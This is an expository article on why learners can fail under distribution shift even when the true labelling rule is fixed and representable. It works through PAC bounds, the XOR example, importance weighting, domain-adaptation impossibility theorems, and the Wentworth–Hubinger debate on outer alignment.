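# Distribution Shift with a Correct Target: Why Generalization Fails and How This Differs from a Wrong Objective

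## A fixed true rule, a learner that can represent it, and inputs that change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning system receives in training and those it receives in use. A common example is a vision model trained on daytime photographs that has to work at night. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large, general-purpose models that chatbots run on, lists shift as a source of occasional unacceptable errors in these models too.

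Real cases usually have complications. The night photographs may be too dark for anyone to read, some training labels may be wrong, and the model may be too simple to express the right answer. To set these aside, suppose that every input has exactly one true label, that the rule that assigns it never changes, and that the learner can represent this rule. Since a 2020 exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, people have disagreed about whether such a learner can still fail when its inputs change, and about what kind of failure that would be.

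### The terms

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the standard model of learning with an example. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to use a papaya's colour and softness to predict whether it will taste good. The newcomer buys some papayas, tastes them, records the results and chooses a rule for judging the rest.

The input, x, is a papaya's colour and softness. The label is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 if it is not. The *target function*, f, is the true rule, which assigns a label to every possible input, including papayas that nobody will ever taste. The newcomer does not know f and sees only examples labelled by it. The *hypothesis space*, H, is the set of rules that the learner can represent and choose from, which might be every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two shades and the softness between these two values".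 A problem is *realizable* when f belongs to H. A *consistent rule* is any rule in H that labels every training example correctly. In a realizable problem, f is consistent, and often many other rules in H are too.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a slightly weaker definition of realizability, which requires only that some rule in H have zero probability of error on the distribution in question. A hypothesis space could meet that condition in training with a rule that is wrong on every input outside the training distribution. Requiring f itself to be in H favors the learner more, because the learner could then in principle be right on every input. The dispute is about this stricter condition.

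The remaining ingredients are two probability distributions over inputs. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each input in training, and the deployment distribution, Q, gives its probability in use. The error of a rule h is the probability that h disagrees with f on a random input, so it has one value for each distribution:

err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from P

err_Q(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from Q

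The same f appears in both lines, but the two errors can still be as far apart as 0 and 1, because a learned rule may be wrong only on inputs that never occur under P.

### Covariate shift, changed rules and noisy labels

In *covariate shift*, the frequency of different inputs changes but the labelling rule stays the same. The vision model at night is an example, because a pedestrian is still a pedestrian after dark. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes. A camera fault may blur the images, or the fog may be thicker than the designers anticipated. The training set may contain too few examples of some situations because collecting the data is too dangerous or too expensive. Someone may also import a car designed for American roads into Britain.

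A change in the labelling rule is different because it gives the same input a new label. In 2017, the main American heart associations lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research for doctors. A patient at 135/85 has hypertension only under the new definition. When Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to one US survey sample, the prevalence of hypertension rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, according to *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults*. A model that had learned the old labels perfectly would now misclassify many people, even if they were the same patients it had seen before.

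*Label noise* can mean that the input does not determine the label. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. No rule based only on colour and softness can then be right about both, so the best a learner can do is predict the more likely taste. The term can also mean mistakes in recording the labels, which is how Hodge and colleagues use it. The assumption that each input has one true label, correctly recorded, excludes both kinds of noise.

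The boundaries between these cases depend on what the input includes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses newspapers as an example of a changed rule, because what counts as local news depends on where the paper is. But if the input includes the paper's home city along with the article, one fixed rule covers every paper, and a move to a new city becomes a covariate shift. Extra measurements can also reduce label noise, if someone finds a feature that distinguishes the good papaya from the bad one. So whether the rule stays fixed depends partly on the world and partly on what information the learner receives.

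Surveys usually list label shift as a further category. For example, a disease might become more common while its symptoms stay the same. If f determines every label, this is just a covariate shift in which the inputs that f labels "infected" become more frequent.

A simple inequality keeps the two kinds of change apart. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of slides for a short course on transfer learning, derive it for noiseless problems from earlier work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Write f_P for the labelling rule in training and f_Q for the one in deployment. Then for any rule h,

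err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Pr[f_P(x) ≠ f_Q(x)] + d(P, Q)

where x in the middle term comes from P. The last term is the total variation distance, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If the rule never changes, the middle term vanishes. Training can push the first term close to zero. Whatever trouble is left has to come from the distance between P and Q.

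### The guarantee for unchanged inputs

When P and Q are the same, learning theory has a reassuring answer. Let H be finite and contain f, and let the learner see m independent examples from P. Choose a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of bad luck δ. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule has error at most ε. Some allowance for bad luck is unavoidable, since the newcomer might by chance taste nothing but bad papayas.

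For the proof, a rule is bad if its error on P exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a random training example wrong with probability greater than ε, so it gets one right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, and the probability that at least one of them gets all m examples right is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

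For a hypothesis space of 2^20 rules, about a million, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.01 gives about 1,686 examples. Any particular bad rule has less than one chance in twenty million of fitting all of them, so the chance that at least one bad rule among the million does so is at most 5%.

The requirement grows slowly with the number of rules. Doubling H costs only about 69 more examples at this accuracy. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the set of all predictors that a C++ program of up to a billion bits can implement. That set is finite too, and the same formula asks for roughly 70 billion examples. (For many infinite spaces there are similar results, in which a measure of richness called the VC dimension does the work of ln|H|.)

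The guarantee applies simultaneously to all the rules that fit, so it holds whether the learner picks the simplest one or picks at random.

Only one step of the proof uses the assumption that training and deployment have the same distribution. That step takes the probability that a training example exposes a rule as wrong to be at least the rule's error rate in deployment. If the deployment distribution Q differs from the training distribution P, the learner needs to eliminate rules with a large err_Q, but each example still exposes a rule h with probability err_P(h). If err_P(h) = 0, then h is consistent with all m training examples with probability 1, however large m is, so more data from P cannot eliminate it. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the classical guarantee to an exam that contains only the types of problem the class has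 covered.

### A rule that fits every example and is always wrong

The same paper has an example small enough to check by hand. The input is two bits, x1 and x2, and the true label is x1. x2 happens to be 0 throughout training. The rules the learner can represent include "x1 XOR x2", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

| x1 | x2 | True label (x1) | x1 XOR x2 | Where the input occurs |
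|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Deployment |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Deployment |

When x2 is 0 the two rules agree, so XOR has zero error on P and no number of training examples can rule it out. XOR is wrong whenever x2 is 1, so err_Q is 1. The distribution of x1, the only bit that affects the true label, can be the same under P and Q.

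Each input has one true label, the rule stays the same throughout, and the learner could have chosen it, so all of the assumptions hold. The finite-class guarantee also holds. There are sixteen possible rules on two bits, and with ε and δ as before, 577 examples are enough to make every consistent rule at most 1% wrong on P. XOR has zero error on P. Once both possible training inputs have appeared, four of the sixteen rules remain consistent: x1, XOR, "x1 or x2", and "x1 and not x2". If x1 is equally often 0 and 1 in deployment, the last two are wrong half the time. Because P and Q have no overlap, Feng and Tian's inequality gives an upper limit of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 on the error, which is XOR's actual error on Q.

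The training labels fit XOR as well as they fit x1, so the training data cannot rule out that the rule was XOR in training and became x1 afterwards. Chen and Xia (2026) show why in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The training distribution determines a labelling rule only on inputs that have positive probability under it. On other inputs the "training rule" can take arbitrary values, so the usual measure of how far the rule has changed is undefined there. The training data therefore do not establish that a single f covers all four rows of the table. The example stipulates this so that the error cannot be attributed to a change in the rule.

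Aaronson and colleagues also give a more familiar version of the example. A neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training image. The network is then shown an image in which that pixel is yellow. The classical theory does not rule out a network that labels images correctly when the pixel is red but swaps cats and dogs when it is yellow, because that rule fits the training images perfectly and is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the correct one. They add that nobody seriously expects practical systems to fail in this case. The example shows that fitting the training data is not enough to rule out the failure, but it does not show how often real learners pick such a rule.

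### A wrong objective

Training uses a score, either a loss to reduce or a reward to increase. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, stressed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the objective a model learns to follow may differ from the loss function it is trained on. He had in mind models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. The XOR learner is far simpler, but we can still ask whether the fault lies in the score or in what the model learned from it.

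*Objective misspecification* is an error in the loss, the reward or the labels that makes unwanted behaviour score well. If the person who tasted the training papayas liked them sour and labelled the unripe ones "tasty", a learner that matched every label would pick bad fruit for everyone else, even if the inputs did not shift.

In the XOR example, every training label was correct, and a loss that counts wrong answers would have penalised the learned rule on the first input with x2 = 1. Does this kind of error still occur when the target is fixed and noise-free and the learner can represent it? If so, is the objective wrong, or is this a different kind of failure?

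## The view that a representable, deterministic target removes the problem

One answer is that the error disappears under these assumptions, because they exclude the complications that cause generalization failures. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth took this position in the comments under his post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He and Hubinger were arguing about how to define outer alignment, meaning whether the training objective specifies the intended behaviour. Hubinger wanted to judge an objective by the models that do best on it after perfect training on infinite data, and they disagreed about what infinite data would achieve.

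### The argument over infinite data

Wentworth first objected that even infinite data will not help if it comes from a different distribution than the deployment inputs. Another commenter, who had discussed the definition with Hubinger, replied that "infinite data" was meant to include the deployment data, so that every possible input would appear in training. Hubinger's own wording, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), was that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters.

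Wentworth thought that this still didn't determine which model was best, because such a data set might draw 25% or 98% of its inputs from the training distribution, and the best model could differ between the two cases. The share of deployment data could even shrink toward zero as the data set grew, and then the best model in the limit would be whichever did best on the training distribution. A learner that minimizes average loss will make mistakes on rare inputs if that improves its performance on common ones.

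Hubinger replied that supervised learning, in which every training input comes with a label, has no such trade-off, because perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare. This follows from the definition of err_P, since a wrong answer on any input with positive probability makes the error positive. If the learner gets a perfect score, it makes no difference whether the mixture was 25% or 98%. Hubinger accepted that reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards, is different, and there he proposed asking for the best policy in the environment that the model will meet.

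But the learner can only reach zero error if some rule achieves it. Wentworth pointed out that this requires identical inputs always to have the same label, and he doubted that real tasks meet this condition. His example was a system that predicts from an MRI scan whether a patient has cancer. The images have so many dimensions that the same one will probably never occur twice in a real data set, so the system can get every training example right. With infinite data the images would repeat, and identical scans would sometimes have different labels, as papayas of the same colour and softness do. The system would then have to give the more common label for each image, and that label may be wrong more often than right if the frequencies are different in deployment.

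Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain image have cancer at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and 70% at a specialist clinic. The best answer in training is "no cancer", which is wrong 30% of the time at those hospitals and 70% of the time at the clinic. The error rate rises because the same image indicates a higher chance of cancer at the clinic, perhaps because its patients have symptoms that the scan does not record. Label noise alone would not have caused this increase. If the figure were 30% in both places, "no cancer" would still be the best available answer at the clinic, however often the image turned up there. The chance of cancer given the image cannot differ between the two places if one fixed rule determines the label from the input.

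Wentworth argued that the problem extends beyond the infinite case to real scans, which do not repeat, because a real learner treats many different images as if they were the same. No practical learner can learn every possible function, and he argued that the overwhelming majority of its information, measured in bits, comes from built-in assumptions or patterns in the inputs, with very little from the labels. For example, there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, so it takes 2^10,000 bits to specify an arbitrary labelling rule, but the labels on a million images supply at most a million bits. If two images differ only in ways that the learner ignores, and one patient has cancer while the other does not, the learner has to give both the same answer, just as it would for two copies of one image. Training will favor the answer that was right more often.

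A learner whose hypothesis space contains f does not have to make this compromise, because f separates every pair of inputs that have different labels. So Wentworth's two sources of trouble each violate an assumption. The repeated scans violate determinism, and the images that the learner cannot tell apart violate representability.

In this context, Wentworth wrote that a model with a deterministic, representable target has "thrown away everything which makes generalization error a problem in practice". He meant this as a criticism of the assumptions, not as a claim that real learners are safe when their inputs change. He thought real tasks violate those assumptions, so a definition that relies on them is of little use for sorting real failures. Hubinger agreed that the assumptions remove generalization problems, and said he wanted his definition to do that.

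He was also talking about learners that had seen every possible input, since that is what "infinite data" had come to mean in the exchange. Without this condition, the remark would contradict his first objection, that no amount of data from the wrong distribution is enough, and the XOR learner would be a counterexample.

### How much coverage is enough?

With the condition restored, the view can be proved. Suppose that P gives positive probability to every input that can occur under Q, and that err_P(h) = 0. Then h agrees with f on every input that can occur under P, which includes every input that can occur under Q, so err_Q(h) = 0. This holds however much the input frequencies change and whichever consistent rule the learner chooses.

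A learner with a finite data set will usually have a small error on P rather than none. In that case we need to know how much more common an input can become. Let B be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), which statisticians call the density ratio. Each input that h gets wrong adds at most B times as much to the deployment error as to the training error, so

err_Q(h) ≤ B · err_P(h)

If B is 100, an error of at most 1% in deployment requires an error of at most 0.01% on P. The learner with about a million rules, which needed 1,686 examples when the distribution stayed the same, now needs about 169,000. That is a large increase, but more data is still enough. In the XOR example, however, B is infinite because inputs with x2 = 1 have zero probability in training.

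### A straight line fitted to a curve

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off between common and rare inputs. Suppose the true rule is y = x², the only inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and there is no noise. The learner can represent only straight lines, so it picks the line with the smallest mean squared error. The input 2 is rare in training and common in deployment.

| Input | True value | Share of training | Share of deployment | Ordinary line | Reweighted line |
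|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 45% | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The ordinary line fits well at 0, where there are many examples, but misses by almost 1 at the rare input 2. Its mean squared error is 0.19 in training and 0.49 in deployment.

*Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each training example by the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). Here the weights are about 0.22 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 4.5 for input 2. Since P(x) times Q(x)/P(x) is Q(x), the expected weighted loss in training equals the ordinary expected loss in deployment. The method requires some knowledge of which inputs will occur in deployment, but not their labels. In the example, it produces the line in the last column, which has an error of 0.19 in deployment but 0.49 on the training distribution, because the large miss has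 moved to input 0. No straight line fits well at both ends, so choosing one requires knowing which end matters more.

Now suppose the learner can represent every quadratic, y = ax² + bx + c. The true rule is the only one that fits all three points exactly. It has zero loss whatever the weights are, so weighted and unweighted fitting give the same answer. The input frequencies mattered only because the learner could not represent f.

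Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) showed this contrast for maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Reweighting helps when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relationship. When the model is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood still converges to the truth under covariate shift. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that no weighted version does better in the limit of large samples.

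These results also apply to noisy labels, provided that the probability of each label given the input stays fixed and the model can represent it. The statistical argument therefore doesn't require a deterministic target.

### A bound without a density ratio

Shimodaira's result left two gaps, as Ge and colleagues point out. It describes what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, and it compares maximum likelihood only with its own weighted versions, so some cleverer method might still do better. Their paper fills both gaps for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. They show that once the number of training examples passes a certain threshold, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

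R ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

R, the excess risk, is the fitted model's expected loss in deployment minus the true parameters' expected loss there. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The number of parameters is d, the number of training examples is n, and c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. S stands for "source", the training distribution, and T for "target", the deployment distribution.

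I_S and I_T are *Fisher information* matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. If I_S is large in some direction, small errors in that direction raise the training loss sharply, so the parameters can be estimated precisely along it. If I_T is large in that direction, the same errors raise the deployment loss sharply. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

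A rough calculation shows why the two matrices appear in this combination. In large samples, the error e in the fitted parameters has covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n. Near the true parameters, the excess risk is about ½ eᵀ I_T e, which averages to about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). The trace therefore adds up the uncertainty that training leaves in each direction, weighted by how much deployment depends on that direction. When the two distributions are the same, the product is the identity matrix and the trace is d.

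For an example, take a linear model with two features:

y = β1·x1 + β2·x2 + noise

Suppose the features are independent with mean zero and the noise has variance 1. The Fisher information is then a diagonal matrix of the feature variances. In training, x1 has variance 1 and x2 has variance 0.01. In deployment, both have variance 1.

| | x1 | x2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training information, I_S | 1 | 0.01 | |
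| Its inverse, I_S⁻¹ | 1 | 100 | |
| I_S I_S⁻¹ (no shift) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| I_T I_S⁻¹ (shift) | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The shift raises the trace from 2 to 101, so the learner needs about 50 times as many examples for the same bound. With 10,000 examples, the typical error in β1 is 0.01 and the typical error in β2 is 0.1. The error in β2 throws predictions off by about 0.01 in training, where x2 is usually around 0.1, and by about 0.1 in deployment, where x2 is usually around 1.

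Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm, including one that reweights the data, can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Reweighting would do harm in this example. If x2 has a normal distribution in both settings, a training example with x2 = 0.4 gets a weight of about 275, and one with x2 = 0.1 gets about 0.16. A handful of unusual examples, and any noise in their labels, would then dominate the fit. The density ratio grows without limit as x2 moves away from zero.

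The bound for ordinary maximum likelihood does not require the density ratio to be bounded. A noiseless example shows why. Suppose that the true rule is y = 2·x1 + 3·x2 and that x2 is always either 0.1 or −0.1 in training, which gives it the same variance of 0.01. The training data include the input (1, 0.1) with the value 2.3 and the input (1, −0.1) with the value 1.7. The true rule is the only linear rule of this form that fits both. The learner will therefore correctly predict 17 for the input (1, 5), even though x2 = 5 has zero probability in training and the density ratio there is infinite.

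This is the best case for the view. The target is deterministic and representable, deployment includes inputs that never occur in training, and two examples are enough for the learner to get all of them right. The earlier theorem required P to cover every input because it allowed any hypothesis space. When the learner can represent only linear rules, whatever it learns about x2 near zero also applies far from zero.

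### When the second feature never varies

The analysis in this example requires x2 to vary at least a little in training. If its variance there is v, the trace is 1 + 1/v, which is 1,001 when v is 0.001 and grows without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 0, the matrix I_S has no inverse and the bound is undefined. x2 is then always 0, so the term β2·x2 is also 0, and every value of β2 fits the training data equally well, no matter how many examples there are.

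Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. For the upper bound, they require the training loss to have a single minimum, though they later relax this for some models. For the lower bound, they require both information matrices to be positive definite, so every direction in parameter space affects the expected loss. They therefore assume both that the model can represent the rule and that the training data are enough to identify it.

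They argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because modern models have enough parameters to represent almost any relationship, at least approximately. But their survey of earlier work includes a proof by Ma and colleagues (2023) that ordinary fitting can be worse than the best available method under covariate shift, even when the true function belongs to the model family. The proof covers certain very flexible families of smooth functions, which have no fixed number of parameters.

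A larger hypothesis space can also make the rule harder to identify. We can write all sixteen rules on two bits in the form

y = a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2

The true rule from the XOR example, y = x1, has b = 1 and the other coefficients equal to 0. XOR has b = 1, c = 1 and d = −2. When x2 is always 0, training determines a and b but not c or d, just as it did not determine β2 in the linear model. If the learner could represent only "x1" and "not x1", a single training example would identify the true rule, and the learner would be right on every input in deployment.

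## The view that error survives because the data leave the rule open

The opposite view is that error can persist even when the rule is fixed and the learner can represent it, because the training data may fit several rules that give different answers in deployment. Its main support comes from research on *domain adaptation*, in which a learner gets labelled examples from one distribution and has to label inputs from another.

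If an input is common in deployment but rare in training, a rule can be wrong about it and still have a small training error. More data from P will fix that. If the input never occurs in training, more data from P may not help, however much there is.

### Inputs that are rare in training

The inequality err_Q(h) ≤ B · err_P(h) depends on the single input whose frequency grows the most. If one deployment input in a billion is new, B is infinite and the inequality is useless, although the new input hardly matters. Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner defined a more forgiving measure in *Domain adaptation* (2012). In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, the *weight ratio* is

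ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E) / Q(E), where E can be any set of inputs with Q(E) ≥ ε

It is never more than 1, because the set of all inputs has probability 1 under both distributions.

Suppose that 0.1% of deployment inputs are new and the others keep their relative frequencies. Then B is infinite. But new inputs can make up at most a tenth of a set that contains 1% of deployment inputs, so ρ(0.01) is about 0.9. If the tolerated error is 0.1%, the new inputs alone form a large enough set, and ρ(0.001) is 0.

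The proof of the classical guarantee needs only one change. If a rule h has err_Q(h) ≥ ε, then the inputs it gets wrong form a set with deployment probability of at least ε. By the definition of ρ, that set has a training probability of at least ερ. So each training example exposes h with probability at least ερ, and the rest of the proof goes through with ερ in place of ε:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ερ)

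For the learner with about a million rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a weight ratio of 0.01 raises the requirement from 1,686 examples to about 168,600. This matches the requirement from the density ratio with B = 100, but the new bound also applies when B is infinite. Aaronson and colleagues prove the same result for infinite hypothesis spaces, with the VC dimension in place of ln|H|.

If ρ is one in a million, the learner needs about 1.7 billion examples. If ρ is 0, the formula gives no number. Aaronson and colleagues think ρ may well be 0 in most cases people care about, because deployment includes inputs that never occurred in training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, a 2019 paper on methods for transferring a model between domains, similarly describes missing coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems.

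### Inputs that never appear in training

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what a learner needs to know about the relation between P and Q. Their learner gets labelled examples from P and also unlabelled inputs from Q, so it can see where it will have to work. They considered three assumptions that researchers often make:

- *Similar inputs.* P and Q give nearly the same probability to every set of inputs on which two rules in H disagree. Write d_H(P, Q) for the largest gap.
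- *A shared good rule.* Some rule in H has a low error on both distributions. Write λ for the smallest possible sum of the two errors.
- *An unchanged labelling rule*, which is covariate shift.

Similar inputs and a shared good rule are enough together, because every rule h in H satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + d_H(P, Q) + λ

Ievgen Redko and colleagues review bounds of this kind in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). They point out that a learner can estimate the distance between the input distributions from unlabelled samples, but usually needs some labels from deployment to estimate λ. When f belongs to H, as in this dispute, λ is 0.

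The distance d_H can be smaller than total variation because it ignores differences between P and Q that don't affect how often any two rules in H disagree. Suppose the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the deployment inputs are the even ones, with each number equally likely within its set. P and Q don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1. But suppose H contains only threshold rules, which assign the label 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on. Any two of these rules disagree on an unbroken run of numbers, in which the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so d_H is only 1/500. If the correct rule is also a threshold rule, then any rule in H that fits every odd number is wrong about at most one even number, the one next to the cut-off. The small H lets the learner generalize to numbers it hasn't seen, as with the straight lines through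 two points.

The impossibility result applies when some rule is good in both training and deployment and the labelling rule is unchanged, but the inputs are not similar. In a version of the construction with numbers filled in, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and H is again the set of threshold rules. Between 0.99 and 1, the only inputs are closely spaced points, numbered in order. Training includes the odd-numbered points and deployment includes the even-numbered ones. The true labels follow either rule A or rule B.

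| Inputs | Share of training | Share of deployment | Label under A | Label under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.97 | 97% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 2% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 to 1, odd points | 1% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 to 1, even points | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

If A is true, the threshold rule that always answers 1 misclassifies 2% of training inputs and no deployment inputs. If B is true, the threshold rule with a cut-off at 0.97 misclassifies 1% of training inputs and no deployment inputs. So in either case a single rule does well in both training and deployment, and the labelling rule does not change between them.

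A and B produce the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs. Any answer the learner gives on an even point agrees with one of A and B and disagrees with the other. Its deployment error if A is true and its deployment error if B is true therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Ben-David and colleagues prove in general that for every learner and all sample sizes, there is a labelling rule, compatible with the two remaining assumptions, under which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

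This result is stronger than the XOR example, which showed only that some rule fits the data and fails. Here every possible learner fails in one of the two cases, however it uses the unlabelled inputs. Importance weighting only changes which case that is. Ordinary fitting puts the cut-off at 0.97, because that gives a training error of 1% rather than 2%, and the resulting rule is perfect if B is true and always wrong if A is. A learner that reweights its examples to resemble deployment gives almost all the weight to the odd points near 1. It therefore always predicts 1, which is perfect under A and always wrong under B.

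A defender of the earlier view could object that neither A nor B is a threshold rule, so the learner cannot represent the truth. That is correct, and it means that the 2010 construction does not satisfy the strict assumptions of the dispute. But it is easy to repair. If we add A and B to H, the true rule is in H and has zero error everywhere, and the argument about the even points is unchanged, because it made no use of H. More generally, if two rules in H agree on every training input and both are live possibilities, then for any learner

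(error if A is true) + (error if B is true) ≥ Pr[A(x) ≠ B(x)], where x comes from Q

The number of training examples does not appear in this inequality.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that similar inputs and an unchanged labeling rule are not enough unless the learner has a single rule that does well on both distributions. Their example uses odd and even points along the whole line. The odd points are all labeled 0, and the even points are either all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. This example matters less here because a threshold rule cannot alternate between 0 and 1, so the failure comes from what the learner can represent.

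They conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" in their setting. It cannot replace either of the other assumptions, and a learner that has both of them does not need it. One reason is that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely appears in both the training and deployment samples. A single fixed rule can then fit almost any labels in the two samples, so the assumption excludes very little.

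The positive result depends on the assumption of similar inputs, which is hard to satisfy. Aaronson and colleagues note that d_H can reach its maximum in their example of the cat and dog photographs, where a single pixel changes colour and nobody expects this to cause problems. So a large distance does not prove that a given learner will fail. They prove their own guarantee, which requires overlap only on the features that the true and learned rules use.

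### Good coverage and a rule that fits only deployment

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found a further difficulty, which arises even when training covers deployment well. They assume that the labelling rule never changes and that every deployment input is at least half as likely in training as in deployment. The learner also knows a very small class of rules, of VC dimension 1, that contains a perfect rule for the deployment inputs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of slides, gives the exact bound. With s labelled training examples and t unlabelled deployment inputs, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

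s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 938 inputs when there are a million possible ones, and about 30,000 when there are a billion. For black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, the minimum is a number with more than 1,500 digits.

A simple case that meets these conditions shows where the square root comes from. The inputs are a million serial numbers, with a random half labeled 1 and the rest labeled 0. Training draws from all of them. Deployment draws only from the 1s or only from the 0s, and the learner has to work out which. Its class contains just two rules, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them is perfect in deployment.

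A single labelled example from deployment would show the learner which half deployment uses. Without one, the learner can find out only if a serial number occurs in both of its samples, because it can then use the training label. With 469 examples of each kind, it can expect about 0.22 such matches, so it usually finds none and has to guess. As in the birthday problem, the number of examples needed to make a match likely grows with the square root of the number of possible values.

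Unlabelled deployment inputs reduce the number of labels the learner needs. With only ten labelled training examples and half a million unlabelled deployment inputs, the learner has about a 98% chance of at least one match. Ben-David and Urner prove a similar result for a wider range of problems. The total number of inputs must be large, but nearly all of them can be unlabelled, and the learner needs only as many labels as the VC dimension would normally require. Urner's doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013), describes the method, in which the learner uses the unlabelled inputs to decide which training examples to keep.

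The 2012 theorem is weaker evidence against the earlier view than its assumptions suggest. The serial numbers have a fixed true rule, but the learner's class does not contain that rule and fits only the deployment half. If the class also contained a rule with no error in training, the learner could ignore the unlabelled inputs and fit its training data. Because the weight ratio is at least 1/2, it would need at most about twice as many examples as without a shift. The set of all possible labellings contains the true rule, so a learner could meet the strict assumption by using that set, but without other knowledge it would have to see nearly every serial number to know the labels.

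The theorem does count against relying on importance weighting. We could use exact weights when fitting the line to three points because we knew how often each input would occur. A learner that has to estimate the weights may need an unrealistic number of samples, and Urner draws this conclusion about reweighting in general.

Serial numbers are an extreme case, because the label of one number gives no information about the label of the next. In many real tasks, similar inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David gives a guarantee for such tasks, using a learner that gives each deployment input the label of the nearest training example. The training data then have to cover every small region that matters in deployment, but not every exact input, so the learner can work on scans even though no two are identical. The part of the error bound that shrinks with more data is proportional to m^(−1/(d+1)),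 where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of measurements in each input. Halving that part takes 8 times as many examples when there are two measurements, and about two million times as many when there are twenty.

### Do worst cases mislead?

In the 2010 theorem we take a learner and then choose a true rule on which it does badly. In practice, nothing selects the true rule to make the learner fail, and a rule such as B, which changes its answer exactly where the training data stop, may be very rare. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2026) think worst-case results give too much weight to hard but uncommon cases, and they measure average error instead.

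In this model, a training distribution, a deployment distribution and a true rule are drawn jointly from a known distribution π. The labels have no noise, and the same rule applies in training and deployment. The learner knows π and uses the samples it sees to work out how probable each rule is. The best strategy is to give every deployment input its most probable label.

Dong and colleagues also consider what happens as the samples become infinite. The learner then knows P, Q and the true label of every input that can occur in training, but of the other inputs it knows only what π implies. Its average error is

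the average over x from Q of 1 − (the probability of the most likely label for x)

The error is zero only if the training labels and π together determine the label of practically every deployment input.

In the example with rules A and B, suppose A is true nine times out of ten. The best learner always answers 1 on the even points. Those answers are all wrong when B is true and all correct otherwise, so its average error on these points is 10%, and even infinite training data will not reduce it. If B is true only one time in a thousand, the average error is 0.1%.

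Dong and colleagues measure the remaining doubt by its entropy, which they call *posterior target label uncertainty*. It is 0 if the learner can be sure of every deployment label and 1 bit per input if two labels are always equally likely. If one label is always nine times as likely as the other, it is 0.47 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, uses this entropy to set a lower limit on any learner's error. With two labels, an entropy of 0.47 bits means an average error of at least 10%, and the best learner achieves that limit here.

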